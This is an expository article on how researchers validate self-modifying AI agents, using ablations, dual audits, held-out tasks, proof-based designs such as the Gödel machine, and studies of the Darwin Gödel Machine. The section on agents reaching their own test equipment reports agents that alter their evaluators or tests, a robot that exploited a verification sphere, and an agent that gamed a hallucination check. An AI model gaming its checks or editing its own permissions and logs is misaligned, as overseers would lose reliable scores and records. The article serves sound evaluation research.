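# Validating self-modifying agents with dual audits and ablation studies: methods and limits

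## What self-modifying agents change and what must be checked

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that makes lasting changes to its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights, so that its later runs start from the changed version. Many papers call these agents "self-evolving." The idea predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was a design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Recent systems try a change, measure the result, and keep the change if the measurement looks good, without requiring a proof.

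The number of such systems has grown quickly. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of agents that write software, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted two methods from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, before the third quarter had ended. Most of these methods are reported to raise scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, and researchers use ablations and audits to find out what produced it.

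### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent puts the model in a loop. A program sends the model a task, the model replies with an action such as opening a file or running a command, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next call. The loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, agents are hard to evaluate for the same reasons they are useful: they work over many turns, call tools and change the state of the systems they work on.

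The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the older word "scaffold" and describes an agent as the model's weights plus the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a harness does. It runs the loop, offers tools, assembles the text for each call, stores memory, shortens text that gets too long, divides work among several loops, and supplies the sandboxes, permissions and logs. An agent free to edit its whole harness can therefore edit its own permissions and the record of what it did.

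Most self-modification happens in the harness. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, only 14 mainly change the model's weights. Harness edits need no retraining, they work on commercial models whose weights the user cannot access, and a person can read them.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the agent's own experience and persistently alters how the agent acts. The plans and intermediate results an agent accumulates during a task don't usually qualify, because the agent normally discards them at the end. The survey also treats full autonomy as an aspiration. In practice, people often set the schedule, choose the tasks or approve the changes.

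### One cycle of self-modification

A hypothetical agent fixes software bugs and is allowed to edit a page of instructions in its harness. Its developers have collected 300 old bug reports, each with tests that pass only if the bug is fixed, and divided them into three groups of 100.

The agent first runs on one group, the training tasks, and fixes 60 of the 100 bugs. An improver, the model or program that proposes changes, then reads the records of the 40 failures. Here the improver is the agent itself under a different prompt. It finds that in 15 of the failures the agent changed code without first reproducing the bug, so it proposes an edit, meaning one lasting change to the agent. The edit adds a line to the agent's instructions: before changing any code, write a test that fails because of the bug.

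The old and new versions then both attempt the second group of tasks, the validation tasks, and a verifier scores their work. Here the verifier is the set of tests attached to each bug report; in other systems it is a numerical reward or a second model acting as judge. The old version fixes 58 bugs and the new one fixes 63. This developer's acceptance rule is to keep any edit that scores higher, so the new line stays, every later run loads it, and the next cycle starts from the changed agent. A chain of versions made this way is called a lineage.

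Repairing a program is easy to confuse with changing the agent that repairs it, which happens when the agent adds a line to its own instructions. Zhou and colleagues stress that a patch that passes its tests is evidence only about the program. The agent may add a bad general rule to its instructions after a successful repair, and a failed repair may contain a correct diagnosis. Agents can also misdiagnose, and the survey cites an experiment in which failures that had never happened led to lasting new harness rules in 15 of 60 runs.

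### Five claims about one edit

The developer can now report a rise from 58 to 63. Readers may interpret this rise in five ways, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The score rose | Old and new versions on the validation tasks |
| The agent became more capable | Old and new versions on tasks that played no part in making or choosing the edit |
| The edit caused the rise | An ablation, with equal budgets |
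| Nothing else got worse | A count of lost tasks, and separate tests of whatever the score leaves out |
| The agent became better at improving itself | Old and new improvers, each starting from the same agent with the same budget |

The claim that **the score rose** requires only that the verifier counted correctly, so it can be true of an agent that has not improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when every proposed edit is worthless. Suppose the loop scores the original agent and then 99 edited versions, all equally good, and keeps any version that beats the current best. Each score equals the true ability plus an independent random error. The second version scored has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. These chances add up to an average of 4.2 accepted edits, all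 of them false commits, meaning accepted edits that bring no real improvement. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score exceeds the first by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of three points, that is a reported gain of about 7.5 points, more than the bug-fixing agent gained. Real loops reuse the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and these exact figures do not carry over, but chance still inflates the reported gain.

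**The agent became more capable.** Developers check this with the third group of bug reports, the audit tasks, which they withhold from both the improver and the acceptance rule and use only to measure an edit's real effect. The improver has read the training tasks, so an edit may fit their quirks. The acceptance rule selects edits by their scores on the validation tasks, so the winning score there is partly luck. The audit tasks avoid both problems as long as nobody uses them to choose anything. A researcher who audits ten versions and publishes the best has used the audit tasks as validation tasks, so the published score is again partly luck.

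A self-modifying agent can improve much more on the tasks it evolved on than on other tasks. Chen and colleagues cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent whose accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on. On two other coding benchmarks, the finished agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. These gains were real, but only about a quarter to a third as large. How developers divide tasks between evolution and testing also matters, because two bugs in the same file may share a solution. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer to separate tasks by repository, date or type of defect instead of at random.

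Even a sound gain on audit tasks does not show in what sense an agent has become more capable. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes more reliable success on tasks an agent could already sometimes solve from success on tasks it could not solve before. A single attempt per task cannot show which kind of improvement occurred.

Audit tasks also reveal good edits that the loop wrongly rejected. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an experiment on data-science programming in which three methods of generating edits produced 288 outputs. The researchers ran the valid candidates on audit tasks, including candidates the loop had rejected. Substantial fractions met the improvement target, but only two of the 288 outputs had passed validation.

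**The edit caused the rise.** An ablation is an experiment that removes, freezes or replaces one part of a system to see how much of the result depended on it. Suppose a later cycle allows the bug-fixing agent 20 test runs per task instead of five. On the audit tasks, the original agent fixes 57 bugs and the agent with both edits fixes 67. With only the new instruction the agent fixes 59, and with only the higher limit it fixes 64, so most of the gain came from the limit. The instruction adds two fixes to the original agent's total but three when the higher limit is already in place. Its contribution therefore depends on what else is in place, and an ablation that only removes parts from the finished system will miss this.

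A higher score may also come from extra effort. An instruction to write a test first makes each run longer, and the old agent might have done as well with the same number of model calls. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparison with a frozen agent that gets the same observations, tools, budget and retries but does not keep the edit. The gain could also be due to chance. One control for this is to give the improver shuffled feedback and measure how much the score still rises.

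**Evaluators must also check that nothing else got worse.** On the audit tasks, the instruction raised the number of bugs the agent fixed from 57 to 59. That gain could consist of eight newly fixed bugs and six regressions, which are bugs that the old version fixed and the new one does not. Zhou and colleagues propose reporting the two rates separately, which here would be 8% and 6%. Reporting both also makes it clear how weak the evidence of improvement is, because a fair coin tossed 14 times splits eight to six or more unevenly about four times in five.

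Gains on some tasks often offset losses on others in this way. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of self-improvement in scientific data analysis, compared 24 evolved versions of agents with their starting points on 20 test tasks. Every evolved version did worse on at least eight tasks, and some showed an overall gain while doing worse on 12. Agents can also get worse in ways that task scores don't measure, such as security or running cost. No experiment can establish that nothing got worse, only that particular things did not, to within some margin.

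Faster and faster score gains along a lineage do not establish that the agent became better at improving itself. In a two-state example from Chen and colleagues, agents A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. A lineage that passes from A to B will seem to have acquired a far better improver, even though the choice of improver makes no difference. More data from the same lineage cannot reveal the error, because each improver has only worked on its own version of the agent.

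The remedy is a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, then audits what each produces. MetaRSI, a system in Chen and colleagues' review, passed such a test, gaining 7.2 points with the updated improver and 4.9 with the original. A test of AIDE², another system in the review, compared an improver that the process had discovered with one that people had designed. The two arms ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the system's developers called the result inconclusive. A different test runs the whole process once with a changing improver and once with a fixed one, to see whether letting the improver change gives better results over a full run.

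Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers run the tests that their claims need, coding 90 papers, posted up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% reported evaluation on tasks not used for any selection, and 22% reported audits of two or more complete reruns. Without reruns, a lineage's good result may be due to luck. Of the 26 papers claiming a better improver, four reported a swap test with matched budgets. A language model did most of the first coding, and in the sample that humans checked, the 60% and 22% figures fell to 45% and 14%. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so the rates may not hold for the whole field.

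### Audits and dual audits

An audit is a check of an edit, or of the agent's runs, done separately from the process that proposed and accepted the edit. Audits include running the versions from before and after the edit on audit tasks, reading the edited code, and searching the logs for actions the agent should not have taken.

An audit can be more or less independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades the independence of the auditor, the model the auditor runs on and the evidence, and uses the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. An audit gets a zero if the auditor runs the audited company's own model on logs the company supplied, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

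Such severity is needed because two graders can share a mistake. Chen and colleagues trained a model against its own judgments. The share of its answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges built on other companies' models, or at least on other model families, also accepted many of the wrong answers. In their mathematical analysis, the audit retains whatever part of the error the two graders share. If an edit raises the judge's score by ten points of pure bias, and the audit grader shares half of that bias, the audit overstates the gain by five points. Using new tasks does not reduce this shared error. A different kind of grader, such as a program that executes the code, does help, but it checks only what its writer thought to check.

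A dual audit checks the same change twice, using different evidence each time, so two benchmarks scored by the same judge would hardly qualify. The literature has no standard protocol under that name, and the term covers several designs. One design tests capability and security side by side. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) reports that its agents' accuracy after self-modification did not by itself reveal any of the three problems the audit found, including greater contact with attacker-controlled content. Another design inspects the edit and then, separately, the runs that follow from it. For the bug-fixing agent, a person might check the new instruction for loopholes while a program compares which files the old and new versions touch.

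Ablations and dual audits also serve different purposes. A change can pass both halves of a dual audit even if its developers are wrong about why it works. Tracing a gain to one line of the instructions with a clean ablation doesn't show that the gain is real, because the verifier that measured it may be faulty.

### When the agent can reach its own test equipment

Ordinary software testing tacitly assumes that the program cannot alter its tests and that no process selects versions of it that pass without working correctly. Both assumptions can fail with a self-modifying agent. The harness it edits may contain the code that runs the tests and records the results, and the acceptance rule keeps any edit that raises the score. An edit telling a bug-fixing agent to skip tests that "seem unrelated" could therefore raise its score, just as an edit that makes it better at fixing bugs could.

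Wei and colleagues accordingly set a boundary in their definition. An agent may revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but it cannot modify the final assessment, which includes the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of self-modification on business tasks, extends the rule to a second agent that organizes the experiment. That agent does not assign scores, but it could affect them by misplacing files or mishandling a crash, so the benchmark keeps its model, prompt, permissions and retry policy fixed while the agent under evaluation changes. Many systems have no such boundary. In 14 of the 90 papers that Chen and colleagues coded, the system alters its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those papers report no fixed outside reference. Scores from different rounds are then no longer on the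 same scale, and they may rise only because the evaluation has become more lenient.

A verifier can be wrong even if the agent cannot change it. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project whose loop accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed the job it was meant to learn. The test used a sphere around an object to judge whether the robot had reached it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

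## The Gödel machine and the demand for proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) sought to rule out false commits by requiring a proof that each rewrite will raise the program's expected utility. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the difficulty of meeting this standard of proof explains why later systems rely on tests.

### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on a computer with a single life of T time steps. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and produces outputs that may affect its environment. In the typical case its utility is the total reward it can expect from the present until the end of its life:

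u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the computer, including the program itself, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value. The calculation includes the time spent searching for proofs, because the machine could have used that time to earn rewards.

The initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms that the designer stores in the program:

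- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's state.
- Environment axioms restrict how the environment may respond to outputs. They can be as loose as "some computable probability distribution" or as tight as a complete deterministic description.
- Reward and utility axioms fix what counts as reward, what each computation costs and what the machine should maximize.
- Initial-state axioms give the program's own starting code. This involves no circularity, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

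The standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and logic complete the list.

The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because listing all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. It gives each technique a share of time proportional to a preset probability P, which is higher for shorter techniques. If a technique can find a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most about f/P steps. This is optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. For a technique of 100 instructions drawn from a set of ten, 1/P is 10^100. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step.

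Each technique can also propose a rewrite. The machine carries it out only if the last line of the proof has this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switch = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switch = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switch is one bit of memory. If it is 1, the rewrite takes control at time t₁; if it is 0, the current program keeps running and searching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. The rewrite may replace nearly everything, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the change scores higher under the old one.

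### What the optimality theorem assumes

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the current program is worth 100 if it never changes, a proposed rewrite is worth 105, and further search would almost certainly lead to a rewrite worth 110. The proposed rewrite fails the test, although it improves on the current program. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rests on this comparison. It states that any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

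Benchmark tests lack this property because they measure only what an agent can do now. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, reports a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark performance and their potential for further self-improvement.

The theorem assumes consistent axioms and a utility function that the designer can state formally. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove any rewrite useful. "Optimal" is also relative to the initial searcher and the available resources, so a machine with a poor searcher may run for a very long time before its first rewrite.

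Consistent axioms can still be false. If the environment axioms leave out something that matters, the machine can correctly prove from them that a rewrite is useful and still end up worse off. For an agent that fixes software bugs, the axioms would have to cover the bugs that users will report and the behavior of the language model that writes the repairs. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-modifying agents with formal guarantees, describes full verification of such programs as computationally intractable because of the large models inside them. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the machine prove statements about probabilities, but those proofs still depend on the axioms describing the possible environments.

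### Improvements without proofs

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and a real one would also miss those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This seems to understate what humans can do, since developers regularly adopt unproved changes based on tests, and many of those changes work.

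Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. They use a simple score: a program gets 1 if it halts on a fixed input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A new program improves on an old one if it scores 1 and the old one scores 0. Running the new program will confirm its 1, but the old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no finite period of watching can establish that in general. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but no computer can list all the true improvements. If the proof system missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete the list by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

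No automatic acceptance rule can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else. Moser and colleagues show this by constructing a program that runs the rule on itself, then outputs 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. The rule therefore either accepts a worthless program or rejects an improvement. Adding randomness to the rule does not help. Hiding the rule's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. These are worst-case results, so useful rules may still exist in restricted settings.

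One such setting limits both the running time and the number of candidates. A rule can then run every candidate and correctly evaluate it by its score within the time limit, which may differ from its true score. In an example that follows Moser and colleagues' construction, a program solves all 100 of its tasks but is too slow to finish any within the limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one task within the limit but fail another entirely. After 50 updates, the measured score has risen to 50 and the true score has fallen from 100 to 50, even though the rule evaluated every update correctly by measured score. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

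The later Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes to its own code instead of proving them useful. Some newer acceptance rules offer statistical guarantees about how often they accept useless edits.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

If a machine rewrites itself repeatedly and its new versions will also act on proofs, the old version needs a reason to trust proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares developed it in later papers. An agent is said to "tile" if it can approve successors that keep its important properties and can approve successors of their own. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent approves a successor by proving that the successor's conclusions will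 be true.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe.
2. A considers building agent B, which is faster but uses the same system T and the same rule.
3. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B will find proofs that A has not found. A knows only that B will act when T proves the action safe.
4. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A must prove within T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
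5. Löb's theorem limits such proofs. If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true," then T already proves X.
6. A can therefore vouch for B's proofs only about actions that A's own system already proves safe. A general guarantee is out of reach.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X," and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves S, then X." Now suppose that T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves S, and combining the two gives a proof of X in T. By the assumption, X is then true. T can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then X," which is S. Since T proves S, it also proves X, by the same steps as before. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, X could be "0 = 1," and T would be inconsistent.

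The obstacle affects even modest rewrites of a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the natural argument that they are good assumes that whatever the searcher proves is true. An outside observer who trusts T can trust A and B equally, so the obstacle is not evidence that B is unsafe.

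One way around the obstacle is to give A a stronger system than B by adding to T the axiom that T's proofs are reliable. A can then approve B, but B's own successor needs a still weaker system, and a finite sequence of systems eventually runs out. Allowing more self-trust can also be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares described an agent that puts off an important task forever because each version trusts the next to do it.

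Another approach replaces proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Removing the obstacle doesn't by itself give such an agent grounds to trust its successor, and Armstrong offered no positive result. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probabilistic approach as only a partial way around the obstacle. Its own construction requires approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so a self-improver can only approach the best possible performance as that period grows.

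A system can also use a fixed checker outside the agent to examine each output as it appears, so the agent doesn't have to certify its successor. People have to trust the checker, and they learn nothing in advance about how well the next version will perform.

### Certified outputs from unproved agents

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement. Its agent writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent may edit its own prompts, tools and procedures, as well as the code that proposes the edits, but not the surrounding program, which runs Lean and keeps the scores.

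That program ignores the agent's reports of success. It rechecks each proof against the original problem statement, rejects the placeholder commands that let a Lean user skip a step, and blocks commands that could substitute a different theorem. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes and reverts or rejects any change to protected files.

The first version of the agent makes one attempt at each proof. Over 15 generations, the system tests edited versions on 76 active problems and favors high scorers when choosing which versions to edit next. It makes the problem set harder as the best agent improves by replacing problems that every agent in a generation has solved. A comparison run keeps the original 76 problems throughout.

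The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 separate problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems. The best later agent solved 45.1%, and the best agent from the comparison run solved 32.0%. The successful versions write a full proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, using tools that check whether the lemmas they cite exist. Goedel-Architect, a proof agent with a hand-designed procedure, reaches 99.2% with a different model.

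Lean certifies every proof behind these figures, but nobody proved that any edit to the agent was an improvement. The overall gain, from 31 problems to 110, is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test problems. The evidence that harder problems caused the advantage over the comparison run is much weaker. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, and they tested nine agents from the run with changing problems but only two from the comparison run, so the first had more chances of a high score. An agent from the second generation of the run with changing problems had already reached 38.9%, when the problem set was only 11% harder than at the start by the system's own measure.

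Banerjee and colleagues' system, SEVerA, extends proof from single outputs to a whole agent program. The user writes a contract, a formal condition that every output must meet. A language model then writes candidate agents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the system discards any candidate the verifier cannot prove compliant.

A candidate is hard to verify because it calls language models, whose outputs nobody can predict. SEVerA wraps each call in a checking routine with a local contract. The routine prompts the model, tests the output against the contract and, if the output fails, prompts the model again with the failed conditions. After five failures, it runs a simple fallback program that the verifier has already proved compliant. In one task, the agent must add annotations that let Dafny verify a program, without altering the program. The fallback returns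 the program unchanged, which satisfies the contract but usually earns no credit for the task.

Every output has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so the guarantee holds whatever the model does, even after retraining. On a set of symbolic mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the planning model never saw the contracts and the system did not enforce them. The full system had no violations on any of these four tests.

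| Test | Success, best earlier method | Success, SEVerA without contracts | Success, full SEVerA | Violations without contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (program verification) | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench (program verification) | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 10.3% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 25.5% |

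The absence of violations follows from a theorem, but the higher success rates were measured, some of them on small samples. The percentages on the airline test correspond to successes in 20 of 38 conversations with contracts and 17 of 38 without. The ablation removes both the enforcement of the contracts and the planner's knowledge of them, so it cannot separate their effects.

The theorem also assumes that the user's axioms are true and that the supplied software components behave as described. The experiments rely, in addition, on the verified Dafny code being translated correctly into Python. A contract covers only what its author wrote down. In the customer-service tests, the contract requires each action to comply with company policy, which an agent can do without solving the customer's problem. The full system broke no rules on the airline test but still failed in 18 of the 38 conversations.

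SEVerA comes closer to Schmidhuber's design than the Lean agents do, because it proves that each new agent is compliant before accepting it. A Gödel machine would have to prove that the new agent is an improvement, whereas SEVerA chooses among compliant agents by keeping the one with the highest score on its training examples.

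## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the fixed-improver ablation

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses benchmark tests in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's design required. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) built it on the premise that editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become a better improver. To test this premise, they reran the system with the improver frozen at its first version. Later projects ran similar ablations on other systems, and two also swapped improvers directly.

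### How a run works

A run starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running shell commands, and a file editor that can only view, create or overwrite whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each of 80 iterations produces one new candidate.

1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
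2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The acceptance rule is therefore very lenient, and most of the selection happens in the draw for parents. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

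w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A childless agent with a score of 50% has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for one with a score of 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, so the system becomes slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

Testing is expensive, so it proceeds in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each candidate first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, candidates that solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks attempt 50 more.

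The same tasks guide the edits and determine which agents become parents, so they serve as both training and validation tasks. The diagnosing model is also given the tests that SWE-bench uses for grading, although the agent has no access to them while it works. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edited code and found no solutions hard-coded for particular tests. In a separate experiment on hallucination, however, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent gamed the check meant to detect it.

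### What the agents gained

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the first agent. OpenHands, the leading reproducible open-source agent in April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same language model. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference between the two Polyglot gains is probably luck, because picking the agent with the highest score favors lucky ones.

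The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, scoring 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved there. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly. It gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and its advantage on Polyglot shrank to 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the model it had evolved with. These figures fit better with the view that the Polyglot run mostly found changes that help o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalize across models.

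Some of the successful edits fixed obvious weaknesses in the first agent. They let later versions view a range of lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Other edits make the agent retry when a patch is empty or changes only test files, or make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Retries and extra attempts use more computation, and the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first one, so a full comparison also needs a baseline with an equal budget.

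One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The only reported repeats are three runs of the full system on Polyglot, which is much cheaper. They averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Freezing the improver

In the fixed-improver ablation, the first agent makes every edit, so the program that writes the edits never changes. The system still keeps an archive, draws parents and diagnoses failures in the same way, and useful edits still accumulate in the agents that attempt the tasks. The other versions in the table all change how the system uses its archive.

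| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Improver fixed at the first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always editing the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed improver, the agent still rose from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the total gain did not require a changing improver. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that the agent became better at improving itself. With 200 tasks, chance on individual tasks gives this difference a standard error of about five points, so it is hard to dismiss as luck on the tasks alone. The variation between SWE-bench runs is unknown. On Polyglot, the ten-point gap is several times the standard deviation between runs, but that standard deviation is a very rough estimate from three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, its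 true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

Even if the gap is real, the ablation does not show what caused it. Over 80 iterations, about 51% of the full system's candidates (41 agents) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 agents) with the fixed improver. The full system may have done better because its improver carried out each request in better ways, or because it broke fewer agents and so had more chances to find a good one. The fixed improver is the first agent, which has to overwrite whole files, and this probably becomes riskier as the code grows. A better file editor does make an agent a better improver, but that is a more modest achievement than learning how to improve agents.

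The two versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the two main ablations about $10,000. Some of that difference arises because better agents attempt more tasks and so cost more to run. Still, nobody knows how far the fixed improver would have got with the same money. Because o1 proposes the edits in both versions, the ablation measures only how well an agent carries out a proposal.

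In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this last restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing two agents, one that does the tasks and another, the improver, that modifies the program. The improver decides what to change and can edit the whole program, including its own code. In the main experiments, it cannot change the tests or the method for choosing parents.

They ran each version five times, for 100 iterations each time, on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted particular research papers, and the other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. The final test required new reward functions that would make it raise its body as high as possible.

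The full system reached a median test score of 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robotics. With the improver fixed, the medians were 0.0 and 0.213. The repeated runs are an important advance on the earlier study, but the gap on paper review is less impressive than it looks. An agent that does not give its answer in the required format scores zero, however well it can judge papers. The first agent scores zero for this reason, and the fixed improver usually failed to correct the problem.

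The formatting failure may also have affected the robotics result. A candidate that fails the first tests in either job is not fully evaluated in either, so an improver that can't get the format of paper reviews right also gets less feedback on its reward functions. The reported significance, p < 0.05 on both jobs, is also borderline. If the team's signed-rank test compares five pairs of runs, its exact two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.0625.

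Another comparison in the same study suggests that the initial improver was a weak baseline. The researchers adapted the original Darwin Gödel Machine by hand, rewriting its fixed diagnosis step for the two new tasks. This version scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its difference from the full hyperagent system was not statistically significant. The self-editing improver usefully replaced some skilled human work but did not clearly outperform it.

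### Smaller gaps in SelfSearch

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested the fixed improver with much stronger models. The agent edits itself without seeing any benchmark scores. It reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls, code changes and results of local checks, and looks for difficulties that a better tool or procedure would remove. Two lineages run in parallel for ten generations. The instructions for one emphasize missing abilities, while the instructions for the other emphasize changing course when a plan fails. Each lineage reads the latest records of both.

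The starting agent is adapted from the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent and has a similarly crude file editor. With 2026 models it solves 75.0% or 81.7% of a set of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks. That is far more than the best evolved agent solved with a 2024 model on an overlapping set, so a better harness has less room to raise the score.

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
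| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No records of earlier edits | 74.2% | 83.8% |

The last three rows give the average scores of the final agents from the two lineages, with 240 attempts per average. Fixing the improver lowered the average by 1.7 points (4 attempts) with the GPT models and 2.9 points (7 attempts) with the DeepSeek models. Removing the records lowered it by 2.1 points (5 attempts) and 2.9 points (7 attempts), respectively.

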